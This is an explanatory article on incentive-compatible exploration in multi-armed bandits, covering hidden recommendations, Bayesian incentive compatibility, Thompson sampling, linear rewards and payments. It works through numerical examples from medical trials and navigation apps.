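The planner could pay people to explore, but Mansour and colleagues see two drawbacks. Money for joining a medical trial appeals more to poorer patients, so the results may not hold for everyone else. Payments and discounts also do not fully make up for a bad medical outcome or a bad meal. Their alternative relies on information asymmetry, since the planner has seen earlier results that the agents have not.

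### What does incentive compatibility require?

Let A_t be the arm that the planner recommends in round t, and let X_i be the reward of arm i, or its true average if rewards are noisy. A policy is Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC) if, in every round and for every arm i that it might recommend,

E[X_i | A_t = i] ≥ E[X_j | A_t = i], for every arm j.

The agent works out these expectations from her prior, the planner's announced policy, her place in line and the recommendation itself. She assumes that earlier agents followed their recommendations, and she follows hers if two arms tie.

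An agent can always ignore the advice and take the arm with the highest prior average, so a BIC policy must give her at least that average in expectation. This is enough for BIC with two arms but not with three or more, because she can treat the recommendation as evidence about the other arms. If the planner recommends arm 3 mainly when arm 1 has done badly, an agent told to take arm 3 may conclude that arm 1 is poor and take arm 2 instead.

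The definition also relies on strong assumptions about people. The planner must commit to its policy in advance, and agents must trust the planner to follow it. Agents must also update their beliefs correctly and care only about expected reward.

The phrase "incentive-compatible bandits" can also refer to a different problem, in which the arms are people or firms with their own interests. Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins (2023), in *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, study online labour markets where a platform picks one worker in each round. Workers want many jobs for little effort, so they may do worse work than they are capable of, and the platform has to choose workers in a way that gives them a reason to do good work. The paper also describes related work in which each arm can keep part of its reward, and the arms may tacitly collude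 to leave the planner with very little. When the self-interested people are instead the ones choosing among the arms, nobody can alter the arms' rewards, and the planner has to influence those people's choices.

### What happens if everyone sees all the results?

Suppose arm 1's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and arm 2's reward is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Each arm's reward stays the same in every round. The prior averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so agent 1 takes arm 1.

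If the planner publishes agent 1's reward, agent 2 compares it with 0.4, the average reward of arm 2. She tries arm 2 only if arm 1 paid less than 0.4. In the other 60% of cases she takes arm 1, and so does everyone after her, because nobody has learned anything new. In 24% of all cases, arm 2 would have paid 1 but nobody ever tries it.

Maran, McMahan and Sauerberg call this herding in *Noble Deceit*. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) describe a possible real case in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*. An Israeli court ordered the government to reveal the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The evidence was far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to go abroad for the operation, and transplants in Israel virtually stopped.

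Publishing nothing is worse still, since every agent then takes arm 1. The planner can do better by keeping the results to itself and announcing the following policy:

1. Agent 1 gets arm 1.
2. Agent 2 gets arm 2 if arm 1 paid at most 0.8, and arm 1 otherwise.
3. Agent 3 gets arm 2 if it paid 1 or if nobody has tried it yet, and arm 1 otherwise.
4. Everyone after that gets the better arm.

Agent 1 has no reason to object, because the planner knows no more than she does.

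If the planner recommends arm 2 to agent 2, she can infer that arm 1 paid somewhere between 0 and 0.8. Arm 1's average in that range is 0.4, the same as arm 2's, so she follows the advice. If the cut-off were 0.9 instead of 0.8, arm 1's average would be 0.45 and she would refuse. If the planner recommends arm 1, she knows that it paid more than 0.8.

Agent 3 has to consider two possible reasons for hearing "arm 2". One is that agent 2 tried the arm and it paid 1, which has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Arm 1 is worth 0.4 on average in these cases, so following the advice gains her 0.6, and the contribution to her expected reward is

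0.32 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.192.

The other possibility is that arm 1 paid more than 0.8 and the planner wants her to explore. This has probability 0.2. Arm 1 is then worth 0.9 on average and arm 2 only 0.4, so her expected loss is

0.2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.1.

The gain exceeds the loss, so she follows the advice. If she hears "arm 1" instead, she knows that arm 2 paid nothing.

By the end of round 3, the planner knows both rewards in every case. The expected rewards of the agents are as follows.

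| Agent | No results published | All results published | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.628 | 0.592 |
| 4 and later | 0.5 | 0.628 | 0.7 |

Agents 2 and 3 would be better off if the planner published everything. They accept the recommendations because, once the planner has decided to keep the results secret, following its advice is the best they can do. The group as a whole gains from the secrecy if there are at least five agents.

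Navigation apps face much the same problem. Waze recommends routes using traffic data that its users send in. Kremer and colleagues report that the company's president admitted the app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route. If it did this too often, drivers would stop using it.

### Why is a bare recommendation enough?

Kremer and colleagues show that a planner who sends agents richer messages, such as star ratings or a selection of reviews, never achieves more than one who only recommends an arm. This is a version of the revelation principle, a standard result in economics.

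Under any system of messages, an agent reads her message and picks the arm that looks best to her. The planner knows her prior and its own policy, so it can work out which arm she will pick and send her only that arm's name. She now knows less, but every message that could have led to this recommendation would have made her choose the same arm, so that arm is still the best choice when she averages over all of them. Each agent uses the same arm as before, and the planner learns the same things.

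Giving an agent extra detail can also stop her from exploring. Suppose the planner recommends arm 2 to agent 2 and also tells her whether arm 1 paid more than 0.4. If arm 1 paid between 0.4 and 0.8, its average reward is 0.6, and she refuses to explore. She follows the recommendation without this detail only because she can't tell these cases from those in which arm 1 paid less than 0.4.

Medical trials already work somewhat like this. According to Mansour and colleagues, informed consent rules require doctors to tell patients about the trial but, as far as the researchers know, not about its results so far. Trial designers try to keep those results secret because patients and doctors might otherwise favour the treatment that seems to be ahead.

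The argument assumes that the planner knows exactly what each agent believes and can calculate her response, and that people trust advice that comes without reasons. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the assumptions about rationality by having the planner show each agent the actual choices and rewards of some earlier agents. The planner decides in advance whose results each agent will see, so it cannot select results that favour one arm. If it divides early agents into groups that do not see each other's results, chance leads some groups to try arms that others abandon.

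### What is the best policy for two arms?

The three-agent scheme is a case of the optimal policy that Kremer and colleagues derive for two independent arms with static rewards. The planner sets rising thresholds i₂, i₃, i₄, … for arm 1's reward. If that reward is at most i₂, agent 2 is the first to try arm 2. If it lies between i₂ and i₃, agent 3 is the first, and so on. Once someone has tried arm 2, every later agent gets the better arm.

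If μ₂ is arm 2's prior average and there are unlimited agents, the first threshold solves

E[X₁ | X₁ ≤ i₂] = μ₂.

Each later threshold i_t is as high as possible, subject to

E[X₂ − X₁; X₁ ≤ i_{t−1} and X₂ > X₁] ≥ E[X₁ − μ₂; i_{t−1} < X₁ ≤ i_t],

where only the cases after the semicolon count towards the expectation. The left side is the agent's gain when the planner already knows that arm 2 is better, and the right side is her loss when she is the one who has to find out. In the example these are 0.192 and 0.1 for agent 3, so she can cover all the remaining cases and the planner needs no fourth threshold.

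The planner explores first in cases where arm 1 gave a low reward, because the agent then gives up less by trying arm 2. If arm 1 gave 0.5, trying arm 2 lowers her expected reward by 0.1, but if it gave 0.9, the drop is 0.5. For the same total expected loss, an early agent can therefore explore in more low cases than high ones. Finding a better arm also increases the reward more when arm 1 is poor, which makes later agents more willing to follow advice.

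With few agents left, exploring may not be worthwhile even if someone would agree to it. Kremer and colleagues therefore stop at the value v where the agent's loss equals the total gain of those who come after her:

v − μ₂ = (T − t) · E[max(X₂ − v, 0)].

With ten agents in the example, v is about 0.84 for agent 3. If arm 1's reward was higher than that, the planner leaves arm 2 untried.

It can take more agents to finish exploring when the arms are further apart. In the paper's own example, arm 1 is uniform between −1 and 5 and arm 2 between −5 and 5, so the averages are 2 and 0. If agents saw all the results, agent 2 would try arm 2 only if arm 1 paid less than 0. With recommendations, she tries it if arm 1 paid up to 1. The formula then gives thresholds of about 2.46, 3.57 and 4.45 for the next three agents, and agent 6 covers the rest. (The paper puts agent 3's threshold at 3.23 and says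 that agent 4 can finish. Its calculation counts agent 3's gain as if arm 2 were always the better arm when arm 1 pays at most 1, but this is true only half the time.)

The number of explorers is limited no matter how many agents arrive. This is because the expected losses of everyone after agent 2 add up to at most μ₁ − μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the prior averages of arms 1 and 2, and each of these agents is willing to accept a loss at least as large as agent 3's gain.

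Exploration becomes easier if agents are unsure of their place in the order. For example, a driver may know only whether she is travelling before, during or after the rush hour. She is more willing to follow the advice because she may be one of the later drivers, who benefit from what the planner has learned. If agents know nothing about their place, each wants whatever is best for the average agent. This is also the planner's goal, so it can explore as if it controlled their choices.

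A planner with some money should spend all of it on agent 2. In the example, paying her 0.1 would make her willing to try arm 2, whatever reward arm 1 had given.

### What changes with more arms?

With three or more arms, the planner also has to decide which arm to explore next, and each recommendation has to be better than several alternatives. Cohen and Mansour (2019), in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, find the optimal policy for any number of independent arms with static rewards, but only if the rewards are very simple. The arm with the highest prior average must pay −1, 0 or 1, or have a continuous distribution that covers all of −1 to 1. Every other arm must pay either −1 or 1.

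Under these restrictions, the planner learns all it needs to know about any other arm from one trial. If the arm gives a reward of 1, no arm can be better, so the search ends. If it gives −1, the planner can discard it. The planner never has to compare two middling arms or decide whether to keep searching after finding a fairly good one.

Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Arm 2 gives 1 with probability 0.3 and arm 3 gives 1 with probability 0.2, and both give −1 otherwise, so their average rewards are −0.4 and −0.6. If arm 1 gives 1, everyone uses it. If it gives −1, agents are happy to try the other arms in turn. The planner needs secrecy only if arm 1 gives 0, because the other arms then look worse.

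When the planner recommends arm 2 to agent 2, the reason may be that arm 1 yielded −1, and this possibility adds 0.2 × (−0.4 + 1) = 0.12 to her expected reward. If arm 1 yielded 0, switching to arm 2 lowers her expected reward by 0.4, so she will follow the recommendation as long as the overall probability of being sent to explore is at most 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.3. Arm 1 yields 0 with probability 0.5, so the planner can send her to arm 2 in 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of those cases. In the other 40%, the planner sends agent 3, who accepts because agent 2 may already have found that arm 2 yields 1.

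Agent 3 is also the earliest agent who can try arm 3. If the planner drew the explorer for each arm separately, it would sometimes pick agent 3 for both arms. Cohen and Mansour avoid this by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 at the start and using it for every arm. If arm 1 gave a reward of 0, the draw works as follows.

| Random number | Who tries arm 2 | Who tries arm 3 if arm 2 pays −1 |
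|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.27 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
| 0.27 to 0.60 | Agent 2 | Agent 4 |
| 0.60 to 0.62 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
| Above 0.62 | Agent 3 | Agent 5 |

Each agent explores at most one arm, and arm 2 always comes before arm 3. Cohen and Mansour prove that, under their restrictions, exploring in order of prior average is optimal if enough agents arrive, here at least nine. Their policy also finishes exploring as early as any BIC policy can.

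Maran and colleagues allow a much wider range of static rewards but do not claim that their policy is optimal. They treat the best arm found so far as a single arm and compare it with the next one, using thresholds like those for two arms. Each comparison lasts a fixed number of rounds, even if the planner learns the new arm's reward early, because agents could learn something about the results from an early end.

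### When can no advice persuade anyone to explore?

Suppose arm 1's reward is uniformly distributed between 0.45 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, while arm 2's average reward is still 0.4. Agent 2 now knows that arm 1's reward, whatever it is, is higher than arm 2's average, so no recommendation can persuade her to try arm 2. Agent 3 can work out that agent 2 took arm 1 and that the planner has learned nothing about arm 2, so she also takes arm 1, and so does everyone after her.

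With static rewards and two independent arms, exploration is therefore possible only if

P(X₁ < μ₂) > 0.

With several arms, Maran and colleagues say that one arm dominates another if its lowest possible reward is above the other's prior average. An arm is explorable, meaning that some BIC policy can recommend it, if no other arm dominates it. It doesn't matter how good the arm might turn out to be. If arm 2 gave a reward of 400 with probability 0.001, its average would still be 0.4 and nobody would ever try it.

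With noisy rewards, the planner never learns arm 1's true average exactly, so the condition concerns what its results might suggest. Mansour and colleagues require that, for some number k of trials of arm 1,

P(E[X₂ − X₁ | first k rewards of arm 1] > 0) > 0.

It must be possible for a run of bad results from arm 1 to make arm 2 look better. Otherwise, an agent who follows advice only when it makes her strictly better off will provably never try arm 2. The first agent told to try arm 2 would know that the planner had seen only results from arm 1, and that no such results could justify the switch.

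The condition can fail even if arm 1 might be terrible. Suppose two roads share a bridge, and the second road takes ten minutes longer on average, with the difference independent of traffic on the bridge and the first road. A slow journey on the first road then raises the expected time on both roads equally, so observing the first road never gives the planner a reason to recommend the second.

### How can a few explorers hide in a crowd?

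Kremer and colleagues adapt their thresholds to noisy rewards by giving a large block of agents the same recommendation and treating the block's average as if it were a single static reward. When it is time to explore, everyone in the block explores together. Mansour and colleagues instead pick one explorer at random from each block. For two arms, their method works as follows:

1. Give arm 1 to the first K agents and work out which arm now looks better.
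2. Divide the later agents into blocks of L.
3. In each block, send one randomly chosen agent to arm 2 and recommend the better-looking arm to the rest.

An agent who is advised to pull arm 2 can't tell whether she is the explorer or one of many agents getting that advice because arm 1 did badly. If L is large enough, the second explanation is likely enough for her to follow the advice.

To find the necessary block length, let D be arm 2's expected advantage over arm 1, given the first K results. If D is positive, everyone in the block gets arm 2. If it is zero or negative, an agent gets arm 2 only if she is the explorer, which has probability 1/L. She follows the advice if

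E[D; D > 0] + (1/L) · E[D; D ≤ 0] ≥ 0.

Call the first term G. Before any results arrive, the average of D is μ₂ − μ₁, so the second expectation is μ₂ − μ₁ − G. The condition becomes

G − (μ₁ − μ₂ + G) / L ≥ 0,

and therefore

L ≥ 1 + (μ₁ − μ₂) / G.

In a noisy version of the earlier example, arm 1 is an old treatment whose cure rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and arm 2 is a new treatment with an expected cure rate of 0.4. The first three patients take the old treatment. The number of cures is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the old treatment's expected cure rate becomes 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, respectively.

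The new treatment looks better only if there were no cures. This has probability 1/4, and its advantage is then 0.2, so G = 0.05. The formula gives

L ≥ 1 + 0.1 / 0.05 = 3.

In a block of three, a patient who hears "new treatment" has an expected gain of 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.05 from the case with no cures. In the other three cases she is the explorer with probability 1/3, and the new treatment is worse by 0, 0.2 or 0.4. Her expected loss is 1/3 × 1/4 × (0 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.05, which equals the gain. In a block of two, the loss would be 0.075, more than the gain, so she would refuse.

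More early results can only increase G, because better information makes the planner's choice of arm more valuable. Here G cannot exceed 0.08, so the block length cannot fall below 2.25, and the smallest workable block is still three patients. Blocks must be longer when the new arm is less promising. If the new treatment's expected cure rate were 0.1, each block would need at least 81 patients, however many early results the planner had.

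### Can any bandit algorithm be made incentive-compatible?

Mansour and colleagues let any bandit algorithm choose the explorer's arm, so it need not be the same each time. They call this a black-box reduction. The planner first collects samples of every arm. After that, the algorithm picks an arm for one randomly chosen agent in each block and sees only that agent's reward. Everyone else in the block gets the arm that looks best based on all the results from earlier blocks.

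With more than two arms, the planner collects the first samples in order of prior average. To persuade people to try arm 3, it needs enough results from arms 1 and 2 to make it plausible that both are worse. The condition on the prior therefore becomes more demanding. For each arm, there must be a probability of at least ρ that it comes to look better than every other arm by more than some margin τ, once the planner has enough samples of the arms that rank above it. The policy is then BIC if the planner collects enough samples of each arm and

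L ≥ 2 + (E[highest reward among the arms] − lowest prior average) / (τ · ρ).

This condition holds for a fixed number of independent arms with bounded rewards and different prior averages, as long as each arm's true average could lie anywhere in the same interval.

The proof works for any algorithm, even one that chooses an arm exactly when that arm looks bad. Even then, an agent who is recommended that arm has only a 1/L chance of being the explorer, and the chance that the arm really does look best outweighs the risk. The block length can stay fixed because agents never see earlier results and the planner's best-looking arm becomes more reliable as data builds up.

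Slivkins describes a version for two arms without blocks, in which the planner tosses a biased coin in each round to decide whether to let the algorithm choose. This is BIC if the probability of exploring is below G/3, with G defined as before. In the two-treatment example, that limit is one patient in 60. The limit from the direct calculation was one in three, but it applies only to a planner that always gives the explorer the new treatment and ignores the results when advising everyone else.

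Because the reduction works for any algorithm, the planner can also have a goal that its agents do not share. Mansour and colleagues suggest that the planner might want to identify the worst arms so that a regulator can ban them. The algorithm would then send its explorers mostly to bad arms, and the explorers would still have good reason to follow the advice.

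## How much learning does incentive compatibility cost?

An incentive-compatible planner can learn almost as fast as an unconstrained one in the long run, but it may need a very long time to get started. Mansour and colleagues give an algorithm for K arms whose regret after T rounds is at most

c_P + c₀ · min{ (K/Δ) · log T, √(K · T · log T) },

where Δ is the gap between the average rewards of the best and second-best arms, and c₀ is a fixed number. Standard bandit algorithms achieve a similar bound without c_P, so this term is the price of incentives. It depends on the prior but not on T, so its effect on the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

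The black-box reduction multiplies regret. With blocks of L agents, a regret of √T becomes about √(L · T), plus the regret from collecting the first samples. Blocks of 81 agents therefore make regret about nine times as high.

### Why can the constant be so large?

Even with two arms, c_P has no upper limit, because people may be very sure that one arm is better. Suppose the expected cure rate is 0.5 for the old treatment and 0.4 for the new one, and beliefs about the old treatment's true rate follow a bell curve. The formula for hidden exploration gives the shortest possible block, no matter how many results from the old treatment the planner has.

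| Standard deviation of beliefs about the old treatment | Shortest block |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 13 patients |
| 0.05 | About 237 patients |
| 0.025 | About 560,000 patients |

Each block produces only one trial of the new treatment. The more certain patients are about the old treatment, the less likely they think it is to have done badly.

The constant can also grow exponentially with the number of arms. A patient who is recommended treatment 10 must find it plausible that all nine treatments with higher prior averages now look worse. If each independently has a one in four chance of looking worse, the chance that all nine do is about one in 260,000. The block length scales inversely with this chance.

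Mansour and colleagues conjecture that such dependence on the prior is an inevitable price of incentive compatibility.

### Thompson sampling after a head start

*The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) shows that incentive compatibility slows the planner's learning only while it collects its first samples. After that, the planner can use Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that draws a possible world from the posterior and recommends the best arm in that world, so each arm's chance of being recommended equals the posterior probability that it is the best arm.

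Suppose again that the old drug is known to cure 60% of patients, while the new one is equally likely to cure 80% or 20%. Before there are any results, Thompson sampling recommends each drug half the time. The patient learns nothing about the new drug from the recommendation, so she expects it to cure 50% of patients and refuses it.

Now suppose that one person has tried the new drug. If he recovered, the probability that it is the better drug is 0.8, and otherwise it is 0.2. Thompson sampling recommends it with these probabilities, so a patient who hears "new drug" can infer that he recovered with probability 0.8. Given the recommendation, she expects a cure rate of

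0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608.

This is just above 0.6, so she follows the advice. One earlier trial is enough in this example.

The general proof compares the planner's estimates with the truth. Let δ be the smallest probability that any given arm is the best, and let ε be the smallest value of E[X_i − X_j; X_i > X_j] over all pairs of arms i and j. The argument for an agent who hears "arm i" is as follows:

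1. If the planner knew every arm's true average, Thompson sampling would always recommend the best arm. Weighted by the probability that arm i is best, its expected advantage over any other arm would be at least ε times that probability.
2. With N samples of each arm, errors in the planner's estimates can reduce this advantage by at most about √(log(1/δ) / N) times the same probability.
3. The advantage outweighs the errors if N is at least a constant times log(1/δ) / ε².

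The proof assumes independent arms. The required N then depends on the prior and the number of arms K, but not on the horizon. For a fixed finite set of possible priors, N grows at most in proportion to K if no arm dominates another. For beta priors (a standard family for unknown success rates), N grows only like log K if people's beliefs are not too strong. If all arms have the same prior average, N is zero.

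The planner must fix the switching time in advance. If it switched as soon as it had enough samples, agents could learn something about the results from the timing and might stop following the advice.

Thompson sampling has regret of order √(K · T), so total regret is at most this plus the length of the first phase. Sellke and Slivkins contrast this bound with earlier work in which incentives multiply regret. This describes the black-box reduction accurately, but the regret bound for the other algorithm by Mansour and colleagues already added a constant instead.

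### How can the chance of exploring grow?

Hidden exploration relies on the possibility that the old treatment has done badly. Once the planner may also have tested the new treatment, patients have a second reason to accept it, because it may have done well. Sellke and Slivkins use this second reason in the ExponentialExploration algorithm.

With two treatments, the planner divides patients into phases and gives everyone in a phase the same treatment. Let p be the probability that it has already devoted a phase to testing the new treatment. The planner makes this probability independent of how good the treatments are. In the next phase, it does one of the following:

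- If it has tested the new treatment, it recommends whichever treatment has the better results.
- If it has not, it runs the test with a small probability.
- Otherwise, it recommends the treatment that looks best on the available data.

Let λ be the expected gain, once the test has taken place, from switching to the new treatment when its results are better. A patient who hears "new treatment" has an expected gain of p · λ from this possibility. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being part of the test costs her at most 1. The planner can therefore run a new test with an overall probability of p · λ, which raises p to

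p · (1 + λ).

The probability of testing the new treatment grows exponentially, so it can start out extremely small. The planner can introduce this small probability because the old treatment's first few patients might all fail to recover, which would make the new treatment look better. A patient who is told to take the new treatment can't tell whether the planner is recommending it for that reason or testing it.

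In the last row of the table, beliefs about the old treatment are about as strong as if people had seen 400 earlier patients, half of whom recovered. The old treatment would have to fail around 100 times in a row for the new one to look better, and the chance of that is about one in 10²⁶. If the new treatment's cure rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, and each phase has about 100 patients, then λ is at least 0.05 and p reaches 1 in about 1,300 phases, or 130,000 patients. The planner is then certain to have about 100 results for the new treatment. Hidden exploration would need at least 560,000 patients for each result.

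With more arms, the planner needs a more complicated rule for the phases after a test. Sellke and Slivkins prove that a suitable rule exists by treating the choice of rule as a game between the planner and an agent who looks for the most tempting alternative. They show how to compute the rule efficiently for beta priors, but not in general.

### For which priors is the cost unavoidable?

A short argument shows that some priors are expensive for every policy. Suppose a BIC policy is certain to try arm 2 within T rounds. Each time the planner recommends it, arm 2 must be at least as good as arm 1 in expectation. If we add up these advantages over all rounds, the expected total cannot be negative. The planner uses arm 2 at least once when it is worse and at most T times when it is better, so

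T · E[X₂ − X₁; X₂ > X₁] ≥ E[X₁ − X₂; X₁ > X₂].

If beliefs about the two arms follow bell curves with averages of 0.5 and 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05, T must be at least about 41. This minimum rises to about 4,100 with a standard deviation of 0.025 and to more than 4 billion with 0.0125. Sellke and Slivkins show that, for such priors, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the strength of the beliefs, measured by the number of past results they are equivalent to.

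When beliefs are strong about only one of two arms, as is common with a familiar option and a new one, far fewer rounds are needed than when they are strong about both. For beta priors, the number of rounds then grows only polynomially with the strength of those beliefs, which is why the old treatment in the earlier example was manageable.

With K arms, the number of rounds is at most of order K³ if every arm could be better than the highest prior average. A refined version of the algorithm reduces this to order K for a fixed number of samples per arm. If some arm could not be better than that average, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with K.

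For instance, suppose there are 100 arms. The values of 99 are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the value of the last is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.45. The last arm could easily be better than any particular one of the others, but an agent who is told to take it could instead pick one of the others at random, and their average is very likely to be close to 0.5. The lower bound is then about 23,000 rounds, and with 200 arms it is about 400,000. If the last arm could be worth as much as 0.8, this obstacle would disappear.

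The conjecture is therefore right about the effect of strong beliefs on the number of rounds, but only sometimes right about the effect of the number of arms. It remains open for regret. In the two-arm example, a planner that used only arm 1 for all 4 billion rounds would have a total expected regret of only about 0.1, because arm 2 is so unlikely to be better. Sellke and Slivkins leave open whether another algorithm could collect the first samples with much less regret than their bound allows.

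### What if arms share features?

With linear rewards, the planner has to learn only d weights, one for each feature, even if there are far more actions.

Sellke (2023), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions*, proves that Thompson sampling is still BIC after enough initial data. The planner needs data about every direction, meaning every combination of features. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the actions taken so far, then for every direction v of length 1,

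(A₁ · v)² + (A₂ · v)² + … + (A_t · v)² ≥ γ,

where γ is of order d⁴, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the prior and the actions. The theorem assumes that the actions have length 1 and are a minimum distance apart, and that the weights are equally likely to lie anywhere in a convex region around zero. More data does not always help here. Sellke gives an example where Thompson sampling is BIC in the first round but not in the second, which cannot happen with independent arms.

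Sellke shows that, for some sets of actions, the number of rounds needed to collect the initial data must grow exponentially with d. Schiffer and Sellke attribute this to corners. In the difficult example, the set of actions has flat sides and the action that looks best at first is a corner, so a little new information doesn't change which action looks best.

### Why is a curved boundary easier?

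Suppose there are two features, so each action is a point in the plane. One set of actions is a disc of radius 1, and the other is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The first weight is 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, so its average is 0.8. The second weight and the noise are each normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The best action at first is (1, 0) in both sets. Repeating it reveals the first weight but nothing about the second. Raising the second coordinate to 0.01 lowers an agent's expected reward by 0.008 on the diamond, but by only 0.00004 on the disc, because the disc's boundary is almost vertical there.

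To learn about the second weight, the planner can recommend (0, 1) whenever the first weight is −1, and with probability 1/9 when it is 1. An agent who gets this recommendation considers both values of the first weight equally likely, so she expects a reward of 0 from every action and has no reason to refuse.

The planner keeps the reward with an overall probability of 1/9, whatever the first weight is, and otherwise replaces it with random noise. This prevents the next recommendation from revealing anything about the first weight. If the resulting number is positive, the second weight's expected value rises from 0 to about 0.06.

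On the diamond, the best action is still (1, 0) after this hint unless the second weight's expected value exceeds 0.8. On the disc, the best action moves to about (0.997, 0.08). The planner recommends this action to five agents and subtracts the first weight's contribution from their rewards. It then uses only the sign of its new estimate of the second weight to choose the next action, whose second coordinate is 0.17. Repeating this with two more groups of five raises the coordinate to 0.33 and then 0.51. If an estimate is negative, the next action has a negative second coordinate of the same size. Agents follow each recommendation because it is the best action given the sign used to choose it.

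With two features, the diamond causes little difficulty because the planner can keep recommending (0, 1) in some cases. With many features, the chance of exploring a new direction this way can be exponentially small. Repeated doubling deals with this on a curved set, since even a chance of one in a billion requires only about 30 doublings.

Schiffer and Sellke use this method on the d-dimensional version of the disc, called the unit ball, and prove that the number of rounds is at most polynomial in d. They make three assumptions about the prior:

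- In every direction, the weights' component exceeds some c_d > 0 with probability at least ε_d > 0, so no direction is sure to be bad.
- The variance in every direction is at least some c_v > 0, so every direction leaves something to learn.
- Very large weights are very unlikely.

The first two are necessary in some form. The probability ε_d is often exponentially small in d, but the bound depends only on its logarithm.

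A polynomial number of rounds can still be very large. Even if c_d and c_v do not shrink as d grows, the bound in the main theorem grows like d⁹ · log(1/ε_d), and with ten features d⁹ is a billion. The algorithm may need far fewer rounds than the bound, but the result is better evidence that curved sets avoid the exponential barrier than that the method is practical.

The initial phase is exactly BIC, but its combination with Thompson sampling is only approximately BIC. Sellke's theorem requires some distance between actions, but the unit ball has actions arbitrarily close together, so an agent could gain up to a small amount ε by choosing an action other than the recommended one. The combined algorithm's expected regret is of order d · √T, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term polynomial in d and 1/ε.

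### Could the planner buy the first samples?

Frazier, Kempe, Kleinberg and Kleinberg studied payments for exploration in *Incentivizing Exploration* (2014). As Sellke describes their model, everyone can see all earlier results, so the planner cannot rely on information asymmetry and has to pay people to explore.

Payments can make people try arms that no advice could. In the example with a known cure rate of 60%, the new drug's expected rate is 50%, so no BIC policy can ever recommend it. A payment worth as much to the patient as a 10-point higher chance of recovery would persuade one patient to try it. Thompson sampling could then run without further payments.

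Researchers have shown that total payments of about √T are enough in other models with linear rewards. Sellke points out that if Thompson sampling takes over after the first samples, the total need not grow with T, though he cautions that the models differ in several ways. For linear rewards, the planner typically has to buy γ · d samples, which is of order d⁵ with his value of γ.

The money could also come from whoever benefits when people try an arm. Sellke and Slivkins suggest that a platform could charge each restaurant an entry fee to pay for its first customers. For beta priors with bounded strength, this fee would grow only logarithmically with K.

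Mansour and colleagues object that payments can attract an unrepresentative group of people, but they acknowledge that such incentives are widely used and that well-developed statistical tools can reduce the resulting bias. The planner could also offer randomly chosen people a payment large enough for nearly all of them to accept, although that would cost more. Schiffer and Sellke add that regulation or ethics may rule out payments in some applications.

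Paying only for the first samples limits how many people the payments attract, but those samples matter a great deal. Thompson sampling is BIC because the planner learns something from the first results about how later agents will fare. If the paid patients respond better to the new drug than other patients would, the planner will recommend it too often until enough unpaid patients have tried it.

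## What if people disagree, or know things the planner does not?

Hidden exploration and Thompson sampling both require the planner to predict how each agent will respond to a recommendation. The standard BIC results therefore add two assumptions to the trust, correct updating and obedience in ties described earlier. The planner and all the agents share one prior, which the planner knows, and agents learn about earlier results only from the planner.

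The earlier two-arm example shows what can go wrong without each of these assumptions. Arm 1's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, and arm 2's reward is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The planner sends agent 2 to arm 2 if arm 1's reward was at most 0.8.

Ties are the easiest problem to deal with. At a cut-off of 0.8, the two arms look equally good to agent 2 when she hears "arm 2", so she might take arm 1. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) lowers the cut-off to 0.799. Arm 1's average is then 0.3995 when she hears "arm 2", so she strictly prefers arm 2.

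The planner can also handle small disagreements if it knows how far beliefs can differ. An agent who thinks that arm 2 pays 1 with probability 0.35 would refuse at a cut-off of 0.8 but accept at 0.7. Agent 3 could then still cover the remaining cases, because with the same belief her expected gain of 0.7 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.159 would exceed her expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. But if the planner doesn't know how pessimistic people might be, it can't choose a cut-off that is sure to work.

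Trust and correct updating matter more. An agent who infers nothing from the recommendation compares 0.5 with 0.4 and takes arm 1, as does an agent who doubts that the planner will keep to its own cut-off. Agent 2 has some reason to doubt this, because once arm 1's reward is known and many people are still to come, the planner would like her to try arm 2 whatever that reward was. If she expects the planner to recommend arm 2 regardless, she learns nothing about arm 1 from the recommendation.

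*Exploration and Incentivizing Participation in Randomized Trials* (2022) says that assuming a recommendation system can conceal information and commit to a policy is a substantial assumption. Immorlica and colleagues point out that an agent must either take incentive compatibility on faith or check it herself, which requires detailed knowledge of the algorithm and sophisticated reasoning. She may also dislike advice without evidence, or the thought that the planner has singled her out to explore.

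Outside information is a different problem, because it weakens the planner's information advantage. If a driver has heard a traffic report or a diner has talked to a friend, the planner may not know what they learned.

### What if some people have already seen the results?

Suppose each agent after the first has a 50% chance of seeing every earlier choice and reward. If the planner knows who has seen them, it can give those agents whichever arm looks best to them and use the original scheme for everyone else.

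Chakarov and colleagues consider a planner who cannot tell which agents are informed. If arm 1 gave a reward above 0.4 and nobody has tried arm 2, an informed agent takes arm 1 whatever the planner recommends, because she expects only 0.4 from arm 2. Under their definition, a recommendation is incentive-compatible only if it suits the agent whatever she may have seen, so the planner can never recommend arm 2 in these cases.

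The long-run result is therefore the same as if the planner had published everything.

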